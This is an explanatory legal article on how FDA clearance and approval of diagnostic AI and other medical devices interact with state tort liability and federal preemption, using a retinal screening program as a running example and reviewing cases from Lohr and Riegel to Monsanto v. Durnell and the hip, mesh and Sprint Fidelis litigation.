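# FDA clearance, tort liability and human sign-off in autonomous medical AI

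## What do FDA review and tort law each demand of diagnostic AI?

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in medical data, such as a photograph, scan or heart tracing, and returns a finding about disease. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell the software. State tort law, the rules under which injured people sue for compensation, determines who pays when the software contributes to an injury. The FDA applies one national statute, while tort law varies by state and judges have made much of it case by case.

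Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye long before vision changes. Suppose an assistant at a primary care clinic photographs a diabetic patient's retinas, and a program analyzes the pictures and wrongly reports no disease that needs a specialist. A year later the patient has lost much of her sight, and she hires a lawyer.

The lawyer will ask the developer how it trained and tested the program, on which patients, and what it told buyers about the kinds of disease the program tends to miss. The clinic will have to say why it chose this product, whether its staff took usable photographs, and whether anyone installed the updates. The doctor will have to explain why the printout seemed good enough to act on. FDA asked the developer some of the same questions before the first sale. It had no reason to question the doctor, because the states, not FDA, regulate the practice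 of medicine.

### Device classes and routes to market

A product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. According to the legal guide Chambers' *Healthcare* (2026), FDA generally applies the same device rules to AI as to hardware, although Congress has excluded some software that advises clinicians. A program that analyzes retinal photographs does not qualify for that exclusion.

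Since 1976, federal law has sorted medical devices into three classes. *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices* (Sarata, 2023), a primer for Congress, gives an example of each: an elastic bandage in Class I, a stethoscope in Class II and a silicone breast implant in Class III. Manufacturers of all devices must follow general controls, which include registering the factory, labeling the product truthfully and reporting serious injuries. Class I devices, which have the lowest risk, are usually subject to no other requirements. Class II devices must also meet special controls, which are requirements FDA writes for one type of device, such as a performance standard or a particular test. FDA must approve each Class III device individually.

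The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* classifies devices by how much regulators know about controlling their risks, as well as by how dangerous they are. A device belongs in Class II when general controls alone cannot give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, but regulators know enough to write special controls that can. It belongs in Class III when they do not know enough and the device supports life, is substantially important in preventing impairment of health, or may pose an unreasonable risk. A new type of device starts in Class III by default, even if its risks are mild. Its developer can get it out of Class III in two ways, and if neither works, the device must go through full approval.

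The usual route through FDA review is 510(k) clearance, named for a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The developer must show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the developer must submit information showing that the new device is as safe and effective as a marketed one, and the differences must not raise "different questions of safety and effectiveness." FDA may ask for clinical data, but only the minimum it needs to decide whether the devices are equivalent. A retinal program might therefore gain clearance by matching an earlier program's accuracy on photographs that specialists have already graded.

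De Novo classification is for devices of low or moderate risk that have no suitable predicate. The developer must describe the device's risks, propose special controls to limit them, and show, often with clinical data, that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. If FDA agrees, it creates a new device type, and later developers can use the first product as their predicate. In 2018, for example, FDA authorized software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery on a brain scan. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 85 later 510(k) clearances under the same product code.

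Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for devices that stay in Class III. The developer must provide reasonable assurance that the device itself is safe and effective, almost always with at least one well-controlled clinical study, and FDA inspects the manufacturing site before it decides. Only this route ends in formal "approval." Most AI products advertised as FDA-approved instead have clearance, which means FDA found them substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market.

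The table gives Alshahrani's count of AI authorizations from September 1995 to June 2026. The median review times come from *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, an analysis of 952 AI devices with data to 2024.

| Route | Usual class | Median review time | AI authorizations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | II | 134 days | 1,553 | 96.2% |
| De Novo classification | I or II | 264 days | 40 | 2.5% |
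| Premarket approval | III | 349 days | 21 | 1.3% |
| All routes | | | 1,614 | 100% |

Alshahrani's figures come from FDA's public list, where each entry is an authorization, so a product appears again when FDA authorizes a new version. Merging the repeats leaves about 1,195 distinct devices. FDA compiles the list largely by searching public summaries for AI-related terms and does not present it as complete. About a quarter of the entries are scanners and other imaging systems, in which the AI often sharpens a picture or positions the patient without making a diagnosis. Radiology accounts for 76.2% of the total. Ten entries are eye devices, eight authorized through 510(k) and two through De Novo. None of the list's six fields records whether a clinician checks the output, so nobody can count the autonomous products from the list alone.

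AI device authorizations rose from 18 in 2016 to 335 in 2025, almost all through 510(k), the route that requires a comparison with an earlier device. Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI*, regards this as a basic failure and traces a breast-density program that FDA cleared in 2020 back through a chain of predicates to products with no AI in them. Kim also says 510(k) has no testing requirements at all, which is too strong, because the statute lets FDA demand data when the technology differs. Alshahrani cites a count by Windecker and colleagues in which 505 of 903 AI devices had a reported clinical performance study and 398 did not. Kim's technical objection, which is harder to answer, is that two neural networks with the same architecture and training data can still learn different things, so similar technological characteristics are weak evidence of similar accuracy.

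On any review route, FDA judges a device against its label. By statute, the agency considers the people the device is intended for and the conditions of use in the labeling, and it weighs probable benefit against probable risk for that population as a whole. A retinal program that misses a few diseased eyes in every hundred can therefore pass if screening with it saves more sight than is lost through the misses.

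### Negligence, malpractice and product defects

Under tort law, courts decide each patient's case individually. To win a negligence suit, the patient must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that its conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this failure caused her injury. The standard is what a reasonable person or company would have done in the same position. A patient could bring such a claim against a clinic that never installed a software update or a developer that released a program without proper validation.

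Medical malpractice is negligence by a health professional. The court asks what a competent practitioner in the same field would have done, and the parties usually call other doctors to testify about this as expert witnesses. Plaintiffs usually sue the doctor, and often the clinic too, because employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence. In the retinal case, the parties would argue over whether a careful primary care doctor would have relied on the printout, given this patient's history and symptoms.

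Product liability shifts attention from conduct to the thing sold, and its usual target is the manufacturer. Sreekumar and Horton, in *Liability and Preemption in the New Regulatory Framework of Data Driven Healthcare*, list the three theories on which such claims proceed:

- A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own design. The clinic might have received a corrupted copy of the retinal program that behaves differently from the version the developer tested. Such claims will be rare for software, since copies are normally identical.
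- A design defect is a flaw in the plan itself, present in every copy. In most states the patient must point to a reasonable and safer alternative design. She might argue that the developer trained the program on too narrow a group of patients, or set it to report disease only when the signs were strong.
- A warning defect is a failure to give adequate instructions or to disclose a foreseeable risk. The developer might have known that the program performs poorly on blurred photographs and left this out of the manual. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a maker often meets this duty by warning the clinician and need not warn the patient.

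Software fits these categories badly. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from software, in medicine and elsewhere. Very few involved AI. The medical disputes fell into three groups. Some patients sued over software that manages care, as in *Lowe v. Cerner*, where the plaintiffs argued that a confusing screen led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. Others sued after a clinician consulted a program and made a bad decision, the same pattern as the retinal case. The third group involved software inside a device, such as an infusion pump that delivered a lethal dose of morphine after a reprogramming error.

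Plaintiffs in these cases had particular trouble with claims against developers. Courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product because it is intangible, and one court in a non-medical case dismissed design claims on the ground that algorithms are not products. Even if a court does treat software as a product, a wrong answer from the program does not prove a defect. The patient must show how and why the error arose, which is difficult for any program and much harder for a neural network that its own developer cannot fully explain. In claims against doctors, Mello and Guha note, it is hard to prove that the physician should have known the output was unreliable for a particular patient, because a program may be accurate for most patients and poor for some.

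This suggests that a developer's liability risk is lower in practice than the list of legal theories implies. But the evidence is limited, because fifty-one decisions are a small sample, most concern ordinary software, and published rulings leave out claims that companies settle privately.

### Autonomous and assistive AI

The outcome of the retinal case may depend on whether anyone was supposed to look at the photographs, which has little to do with the quality of the program. AI is autonomous when people act on its output without a clinician first interpreting the case, and assistive when the output goes to a clinician who makes the decision.

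Whether a program is autonomous or assistive depends on how it is used, and the same code can be either. If the clinic sends patients home based on the printout, the program is autonomous, even though a person took the photographs and handed over the result. If the program marks suspicious spots for an eye specialist who then reads every image, it is assistive. Physicians may not use a program as its label describes. Kim gives the example of stroke software that FDA authorized only to flag scans for early human review. To do that, its model must already have learned to recognize signs of stroke, and physicians who find the alerts reliable may come to treat them as the diagnosis.

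Medical writers often assign liability according to whether a tool is autonomous or assistive. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging*, for instance, places liability on the developer when an autonomous tool is used correctly, and on the clinician when the tool is assistive, since the clinician could have assessed the case independently. This prediction is plausible, and the part about clinicians follows from ordinary malpractice principles. The part about developers is less certain, because a patient harmed by an autonomous program still has to persuade a court that the program is a product and that she has identified its defect.

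### Two judgments on one design

Federal law can also end a tort suit early through preemption, the doctrine by which federal law displaces state law. For medical devices, Congress barred states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones, and courts have read that bar to cover some tort claims. How far preemption protects a developer depends heavily on the regulatory route its product took to market.

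If the suit goes ahead, a court judges the same design under a different test. Lowering the threshold at which the retinal program reports disease catches more disease but sends more healthy people to specialists. A developer can choose a middle setting, show FDA that it balances missed disease against unnecessary referrals well across thousands of patients, and win authorization. The patient's lawyer can then argue that a lower threshold, which would have caught her disease, was a safer alternative design. The test results that helped satisfy FDA may also help the lawyer, because they show that the developer could foresee misses of this kind.

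The decision to include a doctor affects both FDA review and liability. A developer that wants to sell an autonomous program must convince FDA that it works without a clinician's interpretation. If the developer succeeds, it can lose the legal protection of having a clinician who might have caught an error and shared the blame for it. Mello and Guha discuss an example of that protection, the 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*. A heart-screening program had classified a young adult with a family history of congenital heart defects as normal, and the patient died weeks later. The claim against the physicians could go to trial, but the court dismissed the negligence claim against the developer, partly because its license left the final decision to the physicians.

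Black, a lawyer, advises in *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* that presenting an AI tool as an adjunct to independent medical judgment could reduce litigation risk. A developer can follow that advice by requiring a doctor's approval in the license and training materials, without first finding out how many of the program's errors the doctor would catch.

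## When does FDA authorization block a state lawsuit?

The developer of the retinal program may never have to defend its design to a jury. It can ask the judge to dismiss the case before trial by arguing that federal law overrides the state rules the patient relies on. Because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, a state rule gives way if a federal statute explicitly bars it (express preemption) or if it conflicts with a federal scheme (implied preemption). Device makers can raise both defenses, and the patient's claim fails if either succeeds.

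### The statute and its two questions

Until 1976, the federal government left the regulation of new medical devices largely to the states. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that went on sale in 1970, led to serious infections and several deaths. Thousands of tort claims followed, and California and other states began to regulate devices themselves. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which set up the device classes and restricted what states could require of manufacturers.

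Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *§ 360k. State and local requirements respecting devices* bars a state from imposing on a medical device any requirement that is "different from, or in addition to, any requirement applicable" to it under federal device law, if the state requirement concerns safety, effectiveness or another matter that the federal one covers. FDA can grant exemptions. By 1996 it had granted 22, all for state rules on selling hearing aids.

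Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), Section 360k(a) bars a patient's claim only if two conditions are met. The federal government must have established requirements for the particular device, and the claim must hold the maker to a state requirement that adds to or differs from them. Whether FDA has set such requirements depends mostly on how the device came to market.

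### Cleared devices: *Medtronic v. Lohr*

In 1987 Lora Lohr received a Medtronic pacemaker. Its lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart, had come to market through 510(k) clearance in 1982. The pacemaker failed on December 30, 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defective lead was the likely cause. Lohr and her husband sued in Florida for negligence and for strict liability, which holds a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Medtronic argued that § 360k(a) barred the entire suit.

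In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court let all of these claims proceed. It rejected Medtronic's argument that FDA had set a federal requirement for the lead's design by finding the lead substantially equivalent to older ones. The Court said the 510(k) process is "focused on equivalence, not safety," so a lead equivalent to a dangerous older one could be just as dangerous. FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) submission, compared with 1,200 on an application for premarket approval, and it had told Medtronic that presenting clearance as official approval would be misleading. Because FDA had not required the lead to take any particular form, a jury that faulted the design would not contradict any federal decision.

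The federal rules that governed how Medtronic made and labeled the lead applied to nearly every device on the market. They required good manufacturing practices, such as a quality assurance program, and a label that listed hazards and precautions. Under FDA's own regulation, only "specific counterpart regulations" and other requirements specific to a particular device preempt state law, and the Court relied heavily on that regulation in interpreting the statute.

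Most later plaintiffs have relied on another part of the opinion, which says a state may award damages for breach of a state duty that parallels a federal requirement, because the award gives the manufacturer another reason to meet that requirement without adding a new one.

Four Justices thought a duty that judges have developed case by case would rarely be a "requirement," while the other five thought it could be. Justice Stephen Breyer, one of the five, used a hearing aid as an example. If FDA required a two-inch wire in the device and a state regulation required a one-inch wire, the state regulation would have to give way. A jury verdict that the maker was negligent for not using a one-inch wire would have the same effect on the maker, so Breyer saw no reason to treat it differently.

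### Approved devices: *Riegel v. Medtronic*

Charles Riegel had a heart attack in 1996, and soon afterward his doctor tried to widen a blocked coronary artery with a Medtronic balloon catheter. FDA had given the catheter premarket approval two years earlier. Its label advised against use in arteries as calcified as Riegel's and set a pressure limit of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated the balloon five times, to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth. Riegel went onto life support and had emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued Medtronic under New York law, alleging that the company had designed, labeled and manufactured the catheter badly.

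Eight Justices ruled for Medtronic. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the Court in *Riegel* that premarket approval "is federal safety review." FDA had examined the catheter's design, labeling and manufacturing and found reasonable assurance that it was safe and effective. It then required Medtronic to make the catheter with almost no deviation from what the application described. Premarket approval therefore imposed federal requirements on the device. The Court also now squarely held that negligence and strict liability impose state requirements, because a damages award is a way of governing conduct.

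Scalia also argued that juries deserved less deference than state regulators. An agency considers how many patients a device will save as well as how many it will harm, whereas a jury sees only the patient the device injured. By this reasoning, premarket approval of a retinal program would block a claim that it should have used a lower threshold, because FDA would already have weighed missed disease against needless referrals.

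Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, thought this contradicted the statute's purpose. Congress had passed it to protect patients after a series of device failures, and had created no federal compensation for people injured by approved devices. She found it hard to believe that Congress had removed the state remedy without saying so. She also quoted a former FDA chief counsel, who had written that even the most thorough review may miss a product's problems. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with her about the history but voted with the majority because the clause's wording covered more than Congress had foreseen. Ginsburg's account of why Congress acted is persuasive, but she had no good answer to the wording.

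*Riegel* gave strong protection to makers of devices with premarket approval, but few devices had it. In 2005, FDA granted premarket approval to 32 devices and authorized 3,148 through 510(k). Most AI products are likewise authorized through 510(k), and few receive premarket approval. Courts have not settled whether special controls for a Class II device can also count as device-specific requirements, the issue in *Dickson v. Dexcom*.

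### Deceiving FDA: *Buckman*

Section 360k(a) does not block most claims over cleared devices, but implied preemption can still protect their makers. In 1984 AcroMed asked FDA to clear bone screws for spinal surgery. FDA refused, and refused again the next year because it found that the device posed risks that other spinal systems did not. AcroMed and its consultant, the Buckman Company, then split the device into plates and screws, filed a separate application for each, and gave the intended use as surgery on the long bones of the arms and legs. FDA cleared both parts in February 1986. Surgeons used the screws in spines, and about 2,300 lawsuits followed. Many plaintiffs claimed that the companies had lied to FDA about the intended use and that the screws would never have reached the market otherwise.

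The U.S. Supreme Court threw out these fraud claims in *Buckman Co. v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) without relying on § 360k(a). States have traditionally protected health and safety, but a company's dealings with FDA exist only because of federal law. FDA can investigate deception, seize products, seek civil penalties and pursue prosecutions, and it weighs other aims when choosing among these tools. One is to leave room for off-label use, in which a doctor uses a device for a purpose FDA has not authorized. The Court feared that makers facing fraud suits in fifty states would either hold back devices with valuable off-label uses or overwhelm FDA with documents it did not want. Congress had also provided that only the federal government may enforce the device statute.

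Similarly, a developer of diagnostic software might win clearance for a program as an aid to specialists while expecting clinics to use it without a specialist. Patients could still sue over negligent design or poor warnings, as Lohr did. But under *Buckman*, only the government could pursue a claim that the developer misled FDA about how clinics would use the program.

### The gap for parallel claims

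The two kinds of preemption leave a patient injured by an approved device few grounds to sue its maker. She must show that the maker broke a federal requirement, because § 360k(a) bars state claims that would add to the federal requirements. Her claim must also rest on a duty that state law imposes independently, such as the duty to make a product with care, because private individuals may not sue to enforce the device statute.

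Suppose FDA had given the retinal program premarket approval with a fixed threshold for reporting disease. A claim that the threshold should have been lower would fail under *Riegel*. A claim that the developer faked its validation data to win approval would probably fail under *Buckman*. But if the developer had quietly raised the threshold after approval, the patient could avoid preemption under both cases by arguing that the developer had departed from the approved design and had also been careless under state law.

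The appeals courts have disagreed about how much a patient must know before she sues. *Bausch v. Stryker* (2010) is the leading decision among those that require less. According to the case summary in Midpage's *Bausch v. Stryker Corp* (2010), FDA told Stryker that a component of its Trident artificial hip was "adulterated," meaning that the company had broken federal manufacturing rules. Six days later, a surgeon implanted a Trident in the plaintiff. The hip failed, and Stryker later recalled a device with the same catalogue number. The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, revived it. The court rejected Stryker's argument that manufacturing rules written for all devices are too general for juries to enforce. It also treated preemption as a defense for the manufacturer to raise, writing that plaintiffs need not "anticipate or attempt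 to circumvent affirmative defenses" (quoted by a trial judge in Justia's *Laverty et al v. Smith & Nephew Inc*).

Some failure-to-warn claims can proceed under the Ninth Circuit's *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013). Federal rules require device makers to report injuries and malfunctions to FDA after approval, and all eleven judges who heard the case agreed that the plaintiffs could sue under Arizona law on the theory that Medtronic should have warned doctors by making those reports. This theory does not require a new label, which helps it avoid preemption under § 360k(a). But it resembles the claim that failed in *Buckman*, because the plaintiff is complaining that the maker failed to report to FDA. It is also hard to prove because, as Judge Paul Watford noted in a concurrence, the plaintiffs would have to show that the missing reports would have reached their doctors in time to change the treatment.

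Two trial court rulings from spring 2026 show how unsettled the law remains. In *Wieder v. Advanced Bionics*, decided in New York on March 31, a family sued after fluid leaked into their infant's cochlear implant and short-circuited it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, which defends device makers and welcomed the result, the family blamed a silicone sealant that workers applied by hand without proper quality control. The judge dismissed the manufacturing claim because the complaint identified no specific federal rule that this practice broke, even though the approval documents, which would show what FDA had required, were confidential. The family eventually named a rule, but too late for the judge to consider it. The judge also dismissed the claims over design, warnings and marketing. Three negligence claims and related claims for loss of services survived because the maker had not argued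 that they were preempted.

The judge accepted that New York law might sometimes allow a failure-to-report claim like the one in *Stengel*. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, a manufacturer must take adequate steps to alert doctors, and reporting to FDA could be one of those steps. The family lost on this point because its complaint alleged that FDA had received "multitudes" of reports.

*DiToto v. Nevro*, decided in Maryland on May 21, reached the opposite result on nearly every issue. The plaintiff alleged that an approved device was defective when sold and offered its failure as the evidence, which the judge held was enough to proceed. Claims for under-reporting injuries, poor training, misrepresentation and breach of an express promise also survived. Reed Smith, in a hostile account of the ruling, objects that the judge began with a presumption against preemption. That criticism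 is sound, because the Supreme Court said in a 2016 bankruptcy case that it applies no such presumption where a statute has an express preemption clause. The firm also argues that *Riegel* never recognized parallel claims, which is misleading. Scalia's opinion states the rule from *Lohr* but declines to apply it because the Riegels had raised the argument too late.

Six days before *DiToto*, another judge in the same Maryland district rejected a failure-to-report claim in *Merkle v. Medtronic*. A patient's chances can therefore depend on the judge as well as the facts.

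Software makers may face fewer parallel claims than hardware makers. Manufacturing claims have historically had the best chance of avoiding preemption, because a unit that departs from its approved specification violates a federal requirement. Such claims are rare for software, so a patient would more often need evidence of an unauthorized change or unreported failures.

### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

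On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court interpreted nearly the same words in a pesticide statute, which bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a blood cancer. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reviews pesticide labels before sale, had repeatedly concluded that Roundup's active ingredient, glyphosate, was not likely to cause cancer, and had never required a warning.

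The U.S. Supreme Court held 7–2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026) that this clause barred the claim. Justice Brett Kavanaugh based his opinion on the approved label. Before EPA registers a pesticide, it must determine that the label contains every warning necessary to protect health. The manufacturer must then use that label until EPA approves or orders a change. Federal law thus required Monsanto to sell Roundup without a cancer warning, but the jury's verdict would have required it to add one.

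Durnell argued that the state and federal duties were the same, because Missouri law requires adequate warnings and the federal statute prohibits "misbranded" pesticides, a term that covers products without adequate warnings. Kavanaugh answered that this compared the duties "at far too high a level of generality." Almost any warning claim would match a federal duty to warn adequately, so the preemption clause would have no effect. He focused instead on EPA's specific decision about this label.

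Kavanaugh called *Riegel* "dispositive," reasoning that if FDA's approval of a device and its label creates federal requirements, EPA's approval of a pesticide label must do so too. *Riegel* is also stronger now, because four Justices who did not take part in it have endorsed its reading of the device statute.

Durnell also raised the problem that a label may be adequate when the agency approves it but inadequate ten years later, and regulators can be slow to update it. In 2015, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. The majority replied that the statute already deals with new information. Manufacturers must report it, EPA can demand more data and must review each registration every 15 years, and anyone may petition the agency and challenge its answer in court. EPA studied glyphosate again after the 2015 classification and kept its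 position. The majority also pointed out that FDA's power to withdraw an approval because of new data had not prevented preemption in *Riegel*. For an injured patient, though, a right to petition is a poor substitute for a lawsuit, because even a successful petition changes the label only for later users and doesn't compensate the patient.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. Her main argument relied on a provision that registration is no defense to a federal misbranding charge and is only initial evidence that a product complies. She reasoned that approval cannot define the law's requirements if an approved label can still break the law. For example, EPA approved a Roundup label in 1999 with no warning about leaks, then later fined Monsanto for misbranding because the product could leak onto users. She also argued that tort suits push makers to look for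 dangers the agency has missed.

Jackson's dissent gives device plaintiffs limited help. She distinguished *Riegel* partly because the device statute has no equivalent provision, and she accepted that FDA's approval of a device label "might well" create requirements.

Lawyers for device makers have since disagreed about what the decision did to parallel claims, partly because the majority and the dissent each have a footnote 9. In the majority's footnote, Kavanaugh restates Jackson's point that *Riegel* did not consider parallel claims, and concedes that the Court there never assessed whether the plaintiffs' claims differed from federal law. He then explains that *Riegel* controls on a different issue, whether approval creates a requirement at all. The day after the ruling, a Reed Smith commentary (2026) quoted this passage without the words attributing the first point to the dissent, and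 concluded that *Riegel* created no exception for parallel claims. A later Reed Smith commentary (2026) attributed the point to the dissent's footnote 9, which concerns FDA's power to withdraw approvals.

The majority's footnote, read in full, does not change the rule in *Lohr*. Kavanaugh stressed elsewhere in the *Durnell* opinion that Durnell was not accusing Monsanto of using a label different from the approved one. A patient who accuses a device maker of departing from its approved design or label is making that kind of accusation, so her claim should survive as before.

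Claims that rest on broad federal rules are more likely to be blocked. Reed Smith argues that *Bausch* was wrongly decided because manufacturing rules for all devices are as general as the ban on misbranding. The argument has some force, but FDA had found a violation in *Bausch*, so the plaintiff was not asking a jury to second-guess the agency. Against *Stengel*, the firm argues that any new warning is an additional requirement. This argument works against a demand for a new label, but less well against a claim that the maker failed to send FDA reports that federal law already required. *Buckman* is a stronger basis for blocking that failure-to-report claim.

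### The argument from *Loper Bright*

For forty years, courts generally deferred to a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice named after the 1984 *Chevron* decision. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Plaintiffs saw room to argue that an agency's decision about one product should no longer displace state law, since judges no longer defer to agencies about what a statute means. Durnell made a version of this argument, contending that EPA's label rules and approval procedures exceeded its authority.

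The majority in *Durnell* briefly rejected this argument. Congress had expressly told EPA to write regulations and to determine whether each label complied. An agency that makes a decision Congress assigned to it is not asking judges to defer to its reading of an unclear law. The same reasoning applies to premarket approval, because Congress directed FDA to decide whether each Class III device is safe and effective. In *Riegel*, FDA supported Medtronic's reading of § 360k(a), but Scalia wrote that the Court did not need to rely on the agency's view because the statute was clear.

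If *Loper Bright* threatens any of the device precedents, it is *Lohr*, which favors patients. The *Lohr* majority found § 360k(a) unclear and gave substantial weight to FDA's regulation, citing *Chevron*. A maker of cleared devices could argue that this reasoning lost its support when *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron*. The holding on design claims would be harder to overturn, because it rests mainly on the Court's own account of what 510(k) review involves.

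Justice Clarence Thomas raised a more radical objection in a separate opinion in *Durnell*. The Constitution makes federal "Laws" supreme, and he doubted that an agency's decision qualifies, since Congress and the President make laws together. If fully applied, that view would also undercut *Riegel*. No other Justice joined his opinion, and he still joined the majority opinion in full.

### Why drug makers face a different test

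The preemption clause for devices does not cover prescription drugs, so drug makers must rely on implied preemption. They usually argue that they could not have obeyed both state and federal law. The result often depends on whether the company could have changed its label without FDA's permission.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld a musician's award against the brand-name manufacturer of an anti-nausea drug. She had lost an arm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with it. FDA had approved the drug's label, but its rules let the company strengthen a warning first and seek approval afterward. *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) blocked similar suits against makers of generic drugs, whose labels must match the brand-name version. As Jackson explained in her *Durnell* dissent, a generic maker that wanted a stronger warning would have had to ask FDA to ask the brand-name company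 for one. The Court held that this made it impossible to comply with the state duty. Patients who took the same medicine could therefore have different rights depending on whether the pharmacist dispensed the brand or the generic.

Express preemption does not depend on whether the maker could have changed its label without the agency's permission. Kavanaugh wrote in *Durnell* that the claim would fail even if Monsanto had been free to add a cancer warning, because EPA had not required one. FDA lets makers of approved devices make some safety improvements to their labels without waiting for permission. If courts apply Kavanaugh's reasoning to § 360k(a), the maker of an approved diagnostic program could defeat a patient's claim that it should have changed the label, even if it had learned of a new weakness and could legally have warned clinics at once.

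## What has device litigation done to how makers behave?

Patients can rarely sue the makers of approved devices, so if the threat of lawsuits makes companies more careful, those makers should behave differently from makers of cleared devices. Three implants that failed on a large scale allow a rough comparison. Metal-on-metal hips and transvaginal mesh reached the market mostly through 510(k) clearance, so patients could challenge their design in court. The Sprint Fidelis heart lead had premarket approval.

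### Metal-on-metal hips

DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company, began selling its ASR XL artificial hip in the United States in 2005. The ball and cup were both metal, and tiny particles seeped into the joint and damaged the surrounding tissue and bone, according to Legal News (2013). State attorneys general later alleged that DePuy had advertised that 99.2% of the hips were still in place after three years. The registry for England and Wales had reported that surgeons replaced 7% within that time, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. DePuy settled with the states without admitting misconduct.

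DePuy recalled its ASR hip in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000, roughly a third of them in the United States. The company estimated in an internal 2011 document that 40% would fail within five years. In November 2013 it agreed to a settlement that Johnson & Johnson valued at about $2.5 billion, for an estimated 8,000 patients who had already had the hip removed or replaced. Medical Xpress (2013) reported payments of roughly $250,000 per patient. Other ASR suits continued.

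FDA acted after the company did. In 2011 it ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study patients who already had them, and in 2012 its advisers said doctors should recommend the implants in few cases, if any. In 2016 it required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, so makers could no longer use the 510(k) route.

### Transvaginal mesh

Transvaginal mesh is a plastic net that surgeons insert through the vagina to support sagging organs or the urethra. In some women it wore through the vaginal wall and caused pain, bleeding and infection, and surgeons could not always remove all of it. More than 100,000 women sued. The manufacturers paid an estimated $8 billion, or about $80,000 per claimant.

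FDA cleared an early mesh sling, Boston Scientific's ProteGen, in 1996. Ethicon, a Johnson & Johnson company, used it as the predicate for its own sling in 1998, a year before Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen. In 2005 Ethicon began selling a mesh kit called Prolift without new clearance because it had decided that the kit was close enough to a mesh FDA had already cleared. FDA objected in 2007 and cleared the kit in 2008.

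Most of the federal suits went to Judge Joseph Goodwin in West Virginia through multidistrict litigation, in which one court handles the shared pretrial work for many similar cases. In a 2013 trial, Goodwin refused to let the manufacturer C. R. Bard tell jurors that FDA had cleared its mesh. Relying on *Lohr*, he thought clearance was little evidence of whether the mesh was safe. Federal evidence rules let a judge exclude even relevant evidence if it is much more likely to mislead jurors than to help them. Jurors might have mistaken clearance for an official finding of safety. The plaintiff, Donna Cisson, would then have needed experts to explain why it wasn't, and arguments about FDA procedure could have taken up much of the trial.

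The jury awarded Cisson $2 million, including $1.75 million in punitive damages. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers West Virginia, upheld the award and Goodwin's ruling in 2016. Clearance therefore did not protect Bard from the suit, and Bard could not use it as an argument to the jury.

Bard reasonably objected that *Lohr* concerned a 1982 clearance, which predated the 1990 requirement to show that a technologically different device is as safe and effective as its predicate. Some judges admit evidence of clearance. In 2018 a federal judge in Arizona let jurors hear about the clearance of Bard's blood-clot filters and let the plaintiff's lawyers explain the limits of the review. The jury still awarded the plaintiff $3.6 million.

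In 2011 FDA warned that serious complications from mesh used for sagging organs were not rare, and in January 2012 it ordered manufacturers to study them. A few months later, Ethicon announced that it would stop selling Prolift. FDA moved this use of mesh into Class III in 2016, and in 2019 it ordered the last two makers to stop selling mesh for that purpose. Ethicon was facing both lawsuits and an FDA order, so nobody can say how much the lawsuits contributed to its decision to stop selling Prolift.

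### Sprint Fidelis

The Sprint Fidelis lead was a thin wire connecting an implanted defibrillator to the heart. Some wires cracked, which could cause needless shocks or block necessary ones, according to CBS News' *Medtronic To Settle Sprint Fidelis Suits For $268M*. Medtronic withdrew the lead in October 2007 and later estimated that at least 13 people might have died because of the defect. Star Tribune's *Medtronic settles suits for $268M* (2010) puts the number of leads implanted at 235,000, while Twin Cities Business' *Medtronic Pays $268M to Settle Faulty Device Suits* puts it at 268,000.

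About 8,100 people joined about 3,700 lawsuits against Medtronic. A trial judge dismissed the main group of federal cases in 2009, and the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, affirmed on October 15, 2010. The court wrote that *Riegel* and *Buckman* leave only a "narrow gap" for state claims. Bexis (2010), a pro-defense blogger, immediately welcomed that passage. The plaintiffs argued that they could not say which federal requirement Medtronic had broken without seeing its confidential FDA files, but the court still upheld the dismissal of their manufacturing claims.

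One day before that ruling, Medtronic (2010) announced it would pay $268 million to settle the pending claims. The payment averages about $33,000 per claimant before lawyers' fees, roughly a ninth of the average in the ASR deal. Preemption probably explains only part of the gap, because everyone covered by the ASR deal had undergone another operation, while many Fidelis claimants may have had intact leads, since only a small share of the leads had fractured.

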